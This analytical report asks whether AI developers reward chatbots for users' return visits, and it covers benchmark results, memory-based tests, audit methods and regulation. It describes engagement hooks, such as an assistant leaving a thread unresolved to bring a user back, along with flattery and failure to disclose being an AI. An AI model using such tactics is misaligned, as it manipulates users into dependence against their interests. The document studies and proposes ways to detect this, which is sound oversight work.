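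Optimists start with the published methods. OpenAI has used clicks and head-to-head choices, Meta has used rankings, and Cursor has used accepted suggestions, all of which score a response soon after the model writes it. The exception is Ash, a small mental health product, and its maker published the method. If the large developers had found it practical to reward later visits, one might expect at least some of their many papers and post-mortems to mention it.

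A growing part of training also needs no users. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, and training on those checks doesn't reward a model for making users dependent on it. Cursor trains its coding agent largely on simulated tasks. OpenAI noted in March 2026 that its Model Spec once included an instruction to show work on hard calculations, which models now learn to do through reinforcement learning.

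Even when checkable tasks dominate training, a smaller part based on what people like can still determine how the assistant treats users. For example, OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward affected responses well beyond the personality it was meant for.

Optimists can also point to the risk of getting caught. To reward return visits, a company would have to connect each chat to what the user did later, and the engineers who built that system would know about it. After the GPT-4o scandal, an internal document describing such a reward would be damaging in the press and in court. Many OpenAI employees talked to reporters for the New York Times investigation, which mentions no such reward.

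An example with invented numbers shows why optimists should rely more on what employees have told reporters than on what companies have published. Suppose there was initially a 20% chance that OpenAI rewarded return visits, and a 50% chance that the reporters would have learned of such a reward if it existed. Since they reported none, the chance that it existed falls from 20% to about 11%. OpenAI hasn't mentioned such a reward either, but if it would have disclosed one only 5% of the time, its silence alone lowers the 20% to about 19%. The investigation came out in November 2025, so it isn't evidence about models trained since then.

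Advertising hasn't changed the mechanism either, as far as outsiders can tell. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that selects adverts and another that writes replies. This separation is reassuring about hidden product placement but has less bearing on return visits, because a reply that brings someone back creates another chance to show an advert, even if the model that wrote it has never seen an advert.

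### The pessimists' argument

Pessimists start from what companies measure. OpenAI watches return visits, and companies tend to find ways to improve the numbers they judge themselves by.

Revenue gives the labs a reason to train assistants on how users behave across many sessions. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that use becomes "deeper and more persistent" as AI systems turn from a novelty into a habit, and that this predictable use strengthens the company's finances. She was describing a business, not a training method, and people form habits around useful things, but she made clear that OpenAI profits when people keep coming back.

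Advertising adds to this. On January 16, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to test adverts but said subscriptions remained its long-term priority. The adverts appear below answers for users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan. By the end of August they were earning $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, 89 countries and 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

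Advertising revenue is growing fast but is still small for a company of OpenAI's size. Friar reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion for 2025, so the adverts added at most a twentieth to that. With a billion weekly users, $1 billion is about $1 per user per year. If advertising revenue rises in proportion to visits, a version of ChatGPT that raised visits by 1% would earn an extra $10 million a year. Persuading one user in a thousand to pay $20 a month would earn about $240 million a year.

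For now, subscriptions give OpenAI a much stronger reason than adverts do to make people rely on ChatGPT. Subscription income depends on renewals rather than extra visits, and users may renew because the assistant is useful or because it has made them feel unable to manage without it. Subscriptions also have plenty of room to grow, since about 95% of weekly users are on the free plan, according to Sims in *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users*.

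Critics who have written about this mostly focus on advertising. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned in the New York Times whether the company would keep to its principles given its commercial incentives, as Communicate reported. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the pledge on time spent the hardest to keep. Both are predictions about what a company will do under pressure, rather than claims about a particular reward signal, and they have some support because companies have already changed course. Sam Altman had previously objected to adverts in ChatGPT and warned of a dystopian version that tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Google says that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show adverts and that it will tell users if this changes.

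The same article in The Decoder relays a report that OpenAI was exploring whether ChatGPT's memory could personalise adverts. Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have all added memory since ChatGPT did, according to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. The article also describes draft legislation from the Electronic Privacy Information Center that would wipe chatbots' memory between sessions for teenagers. This would stop a chatbot from building on a teenager's state of mind over several weeks, but a lab could still train a model with rewards for return visits, because that doesn't require the chatbot to have memory.

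### Agents that stay

Persistent agents are the newest part of the pessimists' case. OpenAI launched its Dots in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A Dot with access to a user's accounts can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative. Meta has a rival agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

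Suppose an agent books a dentist's appointment on Monday, and on Thursday the user complains that it clashes with her work. A developer who wants better bookings has good reason to penalise the agent for that decision, which requires linking an action to the same user's reaction in a later session. Once that link exists for bookings, it is a small technical step to reward the agent because the user opened the app on Thursday or still had a subscription in March. An agent that can contact people can also directly prompt the user to open the app by sending a message that needs a reply.

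Agents may not increase the pressure overall. As OpenAI pointed out in 2025, an agent can get things done while the user is away from the app, so a good one might reduce visits. Return visits would then be a poor measure of success, and a company might look at whether people keep their accounts connected. That measure depends less on whether someone enjoyed a conversation, but an agent that already handles someone's email and shopping is harder to leave, even if it handles them badly.

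All of this gives companies a motive to train on return visits, and most of it also gives them the opportunity. But pessimists can't show that the large developers do so, and a company can try to bring users back without training its assistant on whether they return. Pessimists reply that outsiders wouldn't know about such training, and that optimists are assuming a reward doesn't exist because it hasn't been published.

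### Could a court or a regulator find out?

Optimists see lawsuits as a deterrent, while pessimists see them as a source of documents. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency. The next month the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, it asked how the companies make money from users' engagement.

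An allegation about design isn't evidence of what a reward contained. Useful evidence would be the definitions of the labels that reward models learned to predict, the settings of training runs, and messages between the engineers who chose those labels and settings. Courts can compel companies to hand over these records, but no court or regulator appears to have made any public. Outsiders still learn about OpenAI's rewards from the company's own posts and from employees who talked to reporters.

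The information could stay undisclosed for years. The Federal Trade Commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. A case can also settle before trial. Both possibilities slightly weaken the optimists' point about deterrence, because a damaging document does a company less harm if nobody outside ever reads it.

Some critics would rather not wait for a lawsuit. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise adverts and those that align models. Separation would keep advertisers' interests away from the people who design rewards, but a team that never sees an advert can still train on return visits. Georgetown Law (2025) asks companies to publish any internal research on whether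 they designed memory to increase engagement and subscription revenue or to improve safety and accuracy. It also asks for controlled experiments on whether longer memory makes models more sycophantic. The experiments would be valuable for other reasons, but they would measure the models' behaviour, which has many possible causes. Documents on why a company built memory would be more relevant to the dispute, though even they might not mention the reward used in training.

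### Facts that would change minds

Most of the disagreement concerns facts that a few people inside each company already know.

| Question | Answer that would move optimists | Answer that would move pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| How late can a user's action come and still affect a response's reward? | Days later, including visits or renewals | No later than the end of the session |
| How does the company measure long-term usefulness? | By whether people keep using the product | By asking people later, or checking how things turned out |
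| Can the training team see which chats came before a return visit? | Yes, for individual users | No, it receives chats without any later record |
| What happens when the version with the most return visits is also less honest? | The company releases it | The company holds it back |

The question about timing is the most important one, and it has to cover both the reward and the labels that reward models learn to predict. Optimists should concede that the company trains on behavior across sessions if those labels include return visits. If complete records show no such label, pessimists should drop the claim that the company trains on return visits, but they could still worry that it selects for them.

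That worry depends on how a company chooses between model versions. OpenAI promised in 2025 to stop letting A/B results override its testers' warnings, and in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, according to Reuters.

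## What changes in practice would show that the incentive has returned?

The public learned from reporters that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A change to what an assistant's training rewards could attract less attention, since it might be one new label in a dataset. The table lists seven changes that would suggest a company had begun to train or select its assistant based on what users do in later sessions, ordered from the most direct evidence to the least.

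| Sign | Where it could be seen | Innocent explanation | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A reward computed from the user's later session | Reward code; data linking chats to later activity | Checking later whether advice worked | Yes for Kuaishou's video feed; not known at a large assistant maker |
| 2. A model that predicts return visits, used as a reward | The labels it learned from | Good help also brings people back | Yes for the mental health chatbot Ash; not known at a large assistant maker |
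| 3. Episodes that span sessions with users who react | Training environment and settings | Practice for tutoring or long projects | In part, with *PsychAgent*'s simulated clients |
| 4. Memory notes rewarded by the user's later satisfaction | Reward for the note-writing step | Good notes improve later help | Not known; research systems reward notes for later correct answers or good responses |
| 5. Return rates that outrank behavioural review | A/B results and release records | Reviewers' concerns were vague, or the version was better overall | Probably, with ChatGPT's HH in April 2025 |
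| 6. Weights updated separately for each user | Stored weights for each account | Learning a person's style | Not known at a large assistant maker |
| 7. Choosing versions daily instead of monthly | Release logs | Fixing faults sooner | Nearly, in Ash's two-day tests of prompts |

Only the first sign is cross-session credit by definition. A return predictor gives a response credit for a visit that may never happen. A long episode might still score each session separately, and a reward for notes affects only what the assistant writes down. The last three signs don't credit any response for a later visit. When return rates count for more than review, later visits determine which version is kept, as they may have done with HH. Separate weights and daily choices only make an existing incentive act faster or more personally.

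### Signs that are easy to misread

A reward from a later session can have a good purpose. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, proposes asking willing users how things went days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, then to train them if the measures proved valid. This would be cross-session credit, but the reward would depend on how users judged the outcome, not on whether they came back.

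Such a survey could still create a bad incentive. Suppose a response helps half the people who receive it, and 30% of that half answer the survey, compared with 10% of the other half. Then 75% of the answers are favourable. If a warmer tone makes disappointed users reluctant to complain, so that only 5% of them answer, the figure rises to 86% even though the response helps no more people than before.

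The second sign could appear with very little new engineering. Nie and colleagues describe models Meta already had that predicted users' reactions. A company with a similar system could add a predictor of return visits without making its episodes longer.

The new label wouldn't have to mention return visits, either. Wang and colleagues use a proxy for them at Pinterest. An image gets a reward only if the user opens it, and the reward is based on the browsing that their model predicts will follow. An auditor who searched the code for "retention" could miss this, but would find it in the notes on why engineers chose the proxy.

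Personal updates also need a closer look. The research system that Hao and colleagues describe adapts its choice of memory notes to each user, but these updates depend only on the user's next message. The system compares the score for each response with that user's running average and estimates whether retrieval caused a bad one. It attributes the problem largely to retrieval if the user is clearly unhappy and no retrieved note resembles her request, and to something else if a relevant note was retrieved.

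### What EUDAIMONIA tests

Outsiders can't inspect a company's rewards, but they can test its chatbot's replies. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark for behaviour that encourages intimacy, dependence or prolonged use. They released its first version in May 2026 and had tested 26 models by the autumn.

The researchers based the benchmark on a design code they wrote with advice from psychologists and safety staff at AI companies. One of the code's rules forbids engagement hooks, meaning tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. For example, an assistant that has finished a cover letter might leave a thread unresolved by adding that it has noticed something surprising about the user's career and will explain next time.

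To find realistic prompts, the researchers searched 1.4 million English opening messages in WildChat for ones that had led ChatGPT to break a rule. After removing near-duplicates, they kept 322. They had language models rewrite messages that had nearly qualified, which added 647 more. When an older model's reply to a message broke a rule, they checked newer models' replies against that rule. This gave them 3,147 checks across the 969 messages, covering nine rules.

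Claude Opus 4.6 judges the replies, and a model's violation rate is the share of checks it fails. Replacing the judge with a model from OpenAI or Google hardly changed how the models ranked. Because the researchers chose messages that provoke violations, the rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

Violation rates fell most for Grok models, from 67.3% for Grok 3 to 13.8% for Grok 4.7 nineteen months later. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% of the checks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, while open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed around 60%. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no real difference.

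The opening messages were released in May, and companies could have trained on them since, so the researchers also kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest violation rates on these too, at 20.1% and 24.0%, so their progress seems real. But two earlier Claude models, which had ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages, fell to 11th and 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more often in the longer conversations.

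A falling score is only weak evidence about return visits, because it combines nine kinds of behaviour. All four models released in September imitated human speech less than their predecessors, but Claude Opus 5.5 failed to disclose that it was an AI 16.3 percentage points more often. A better total could also hide an increase in engagement hooks. The category of engagement hooks is itself too broad, because a reward for longer chats could produce hooks that delay a goodbye. Anyone looking for cross-session credit should therefore count invitations to return separately.

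*EUDAIMONIA* also does not cover long-term interaction. The models answer a single message or continue a conversation of up to five turns, without notes from earlier sessions. A model that tried to bring back only the users it knew well could therefore pass.

### Testing the same model with memory on and off

A tester could look for that behaviour by comparing an old and a new version of an assistant, each with memory on and off. The tester would write histories for a set of simulated users, hold 2,000 chats in each of the four conditions, and have a judge count the replies that leave a thread unresolved to invite a return visit. The judge should not know which version wrote a reply. Suppose these are the results:

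| Version | Memory off | Memory on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4% (80 chats) | 4% (80 chats) | 0 points |
| New | 5% (100 chats) | 9% (180 chats) | 4 points |

With memory off, the new version leaves slightly more threads unresolved than the old one did. With memory on, the increase is 5 points. Subtracting one increase from the other leaves 4 points that depend on memory:

(9 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 4

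Each percentage has some random error, and the four errors combine as follows, where p is the rate in each condition:

standard error = √(sum of p(1 − p)/2,000 over the four conditions) ≈ 1.02 points

The extra change is therefore about 3.9 standard errors. If memory had made no difference, chance would produce a result this large about once in 12,000 tests. This assumes the chats are independent. If they came from 200 simulated users with ten chats each, and each user's chats were slightly correlated (0.1), the extra change would be about 2.9 standard errors, which would still be hard to dismiss as chance.

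The test shows that the new version behaves differently when it has memory, but not why. The company may have improved the memory system, so that the assistant now remembers a user's medical appointment and asks her to report back. The company may also have instructed the assistant to follow up on unfinished tasks. Users may have given more thumbs-ups to personal questions, which would reward the habit within a single session. The judge could also be misclassifying ordinary references to the past as hooks.

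Some of these explanations are easy to check. The tester can give both versions identical notes, which removes any difference in what they remember. The tester can also count only threads that the assistant could have resolved on the spot, such as a withheld second half of an answer, and exclude those it could not, such as a question about next week's appointment. If the 4-point change remained after both checks, it would be more worrying, though it could still have several causes besides cross-session credit.

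### Retraining with a shorter reward

Only the developer can determine the cause, by retraining the new version without any reward from later sessions while keeping the starting model, the memory system and the rest of the training the same. If the rate with memory on falls from 9% to about 5%, the reward from later sessions caused most of the change. If it stays at 9%, the developer should look for another cause.

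Besides setting the discount factor (γ) to zero, the developer has to retrain any reward model that predicts return visits, without using labels from later sessions. The developer must also start from a model that predates the reward for later sessions, and exclude replies by models trained on that reward from the training examples. A habit of mentioning goblins spread through OpenAI's models partly because their outputs were reused in training, and a habit of leaving threads unresolved could outlast its original reward in the same way.

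Removing a reward changes the strength of the training as well as its direction, so the developer could run a third version in which the later rewards are shuffled among users. The model would receive the same rewards in total, but they would be unrelated to its responses. If unresolved threads became rarer in this version too, the link between responses and later visits would be the likely cause of those threads.

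The comparison would need more than one run of each kind. Suppose results from repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. With 2,000 chats per run, a 4-point fall would be about 2.5 standard errors after one run of each kind and 4.3 after three. Repeating a full training run would be expensive, so a developer would probably begin with a smaller model. A clear effect there would be strong evidence, but the absence of one would not rule out an effect in the larger model, which might be better at using its memory.

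If the shorter reward makes no difference, the habit of leaving threads unresolved could still come from selection among candidate models. To check, the developer could run the memory test on the candidates that lost the A/B test. If the winner left far more threads unresolved than the others and was released because people returned to it, the developer selected for the habit.

### What an outside auditor would need to see

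An auditor could learn little from a written promise not to optimise for engagement, since companies can define engagement narrowly. The auditor would need the definition of every label used in training, including the latest moment at which a user's action can change the label. To verify the definitions, the auditor could take a random sample of 1,000 scored responses, delete all records of what the users did after the session, and recompute the scores. Any change would show that the scoring directly used later behaviour. If no score changed, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all scores depended on such data.

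The same check should cover the labels used to train reward models, because a trained reward model may predict a return visit from the text of a response alone. The check wouldn't catch a proxy like Pinterest's, whose reward comes from behaviour within the session. To find one, the auditor would have to read design notes and question the engineers.

To examine release decisions, an auditor would need records of the A/B results for the rejected versions as well as the winner, the behavioural reviewers' objections, and managers' stated reasons for overruling them. For the tests of memory and retraining, the auditor would also need access to old versions and enough computing power, or permission to watch the company run the tests.

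### Do any laws require this access?

None of the audit schemes below names reward labels, training signals or A/B results among the records a company must hand over. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, comes closest because its audits are broad. The European Commission announced in a press release on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks including harm to users' mental well-being.

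An outside auditor must also examine the service every year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Companies must give auditors full access to data, personnel and systems and help them test what they receive, according to a summary of the audit rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The company and the auditor agree on the scope of the audit in writing.

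That scope may not include ordinary conversation. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. Under a narrow reading, an auditor could examine how ChatGPT selects and cites web pages without learning how OpenAI's training rewards ordinary conversations, such as one about a divorce.

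The DSA also lets vetted researchers request data to study risks to society. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate Google's AI Overviews. Researchers could ask OpenAI how often each version of ChatGPT invites users back, with memory on and off, though they might not get an answer.

The EU's AI Act covers training more directly, but it dates from 2024. Its Annex XI, in the text published by Better Regulation (2024), requires developers to document their training methods and "what the model is designed to optimise for". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the requirement applies to all providers of general-purpose models, in as much detail as suits the model's size and risk. The documentation is for regulators, not the public. A company could write that it optimises for helpfulness, as measured by user feedback, without saying how late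 that feedback arrives.

California's new protections for children might affect training in another way. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) on September 10. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to children to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently. Companies must also turn off memory of past conversations by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over.

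The law also allows companies to use a child's personal information from the chatbot only as far as necessary to provide or maintain the service, protect safety or comply with the law. Rewarding a model because a particular child came back might break this rule, although a company could argue that training maintains the service. Auditors must describe the controls that companies use to comply, and they have a right to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask whether children's return visits affect training.

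California's new law doesn't require anyone to answer that question soon. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, most of the duties begin in July 2027, and existing chatbots don't need a first audit until January 1, 2029. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including the maker of Ash, are exempt from the audits until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

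Many other US proposals concern what a chatbot says to users. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covers 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Its category for engagement limits includes rules against urging people to stay, discouraging breaks or rewarding long interactions. A company could obey such rules and still train on return visits if its model learned less obvious ways to bring people back.

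California has also created a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, which begins on January 1, 2027 (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). A company that wanted to prove that its rewards ignore later sessions could hire one of these organisations and give it access to its training records.
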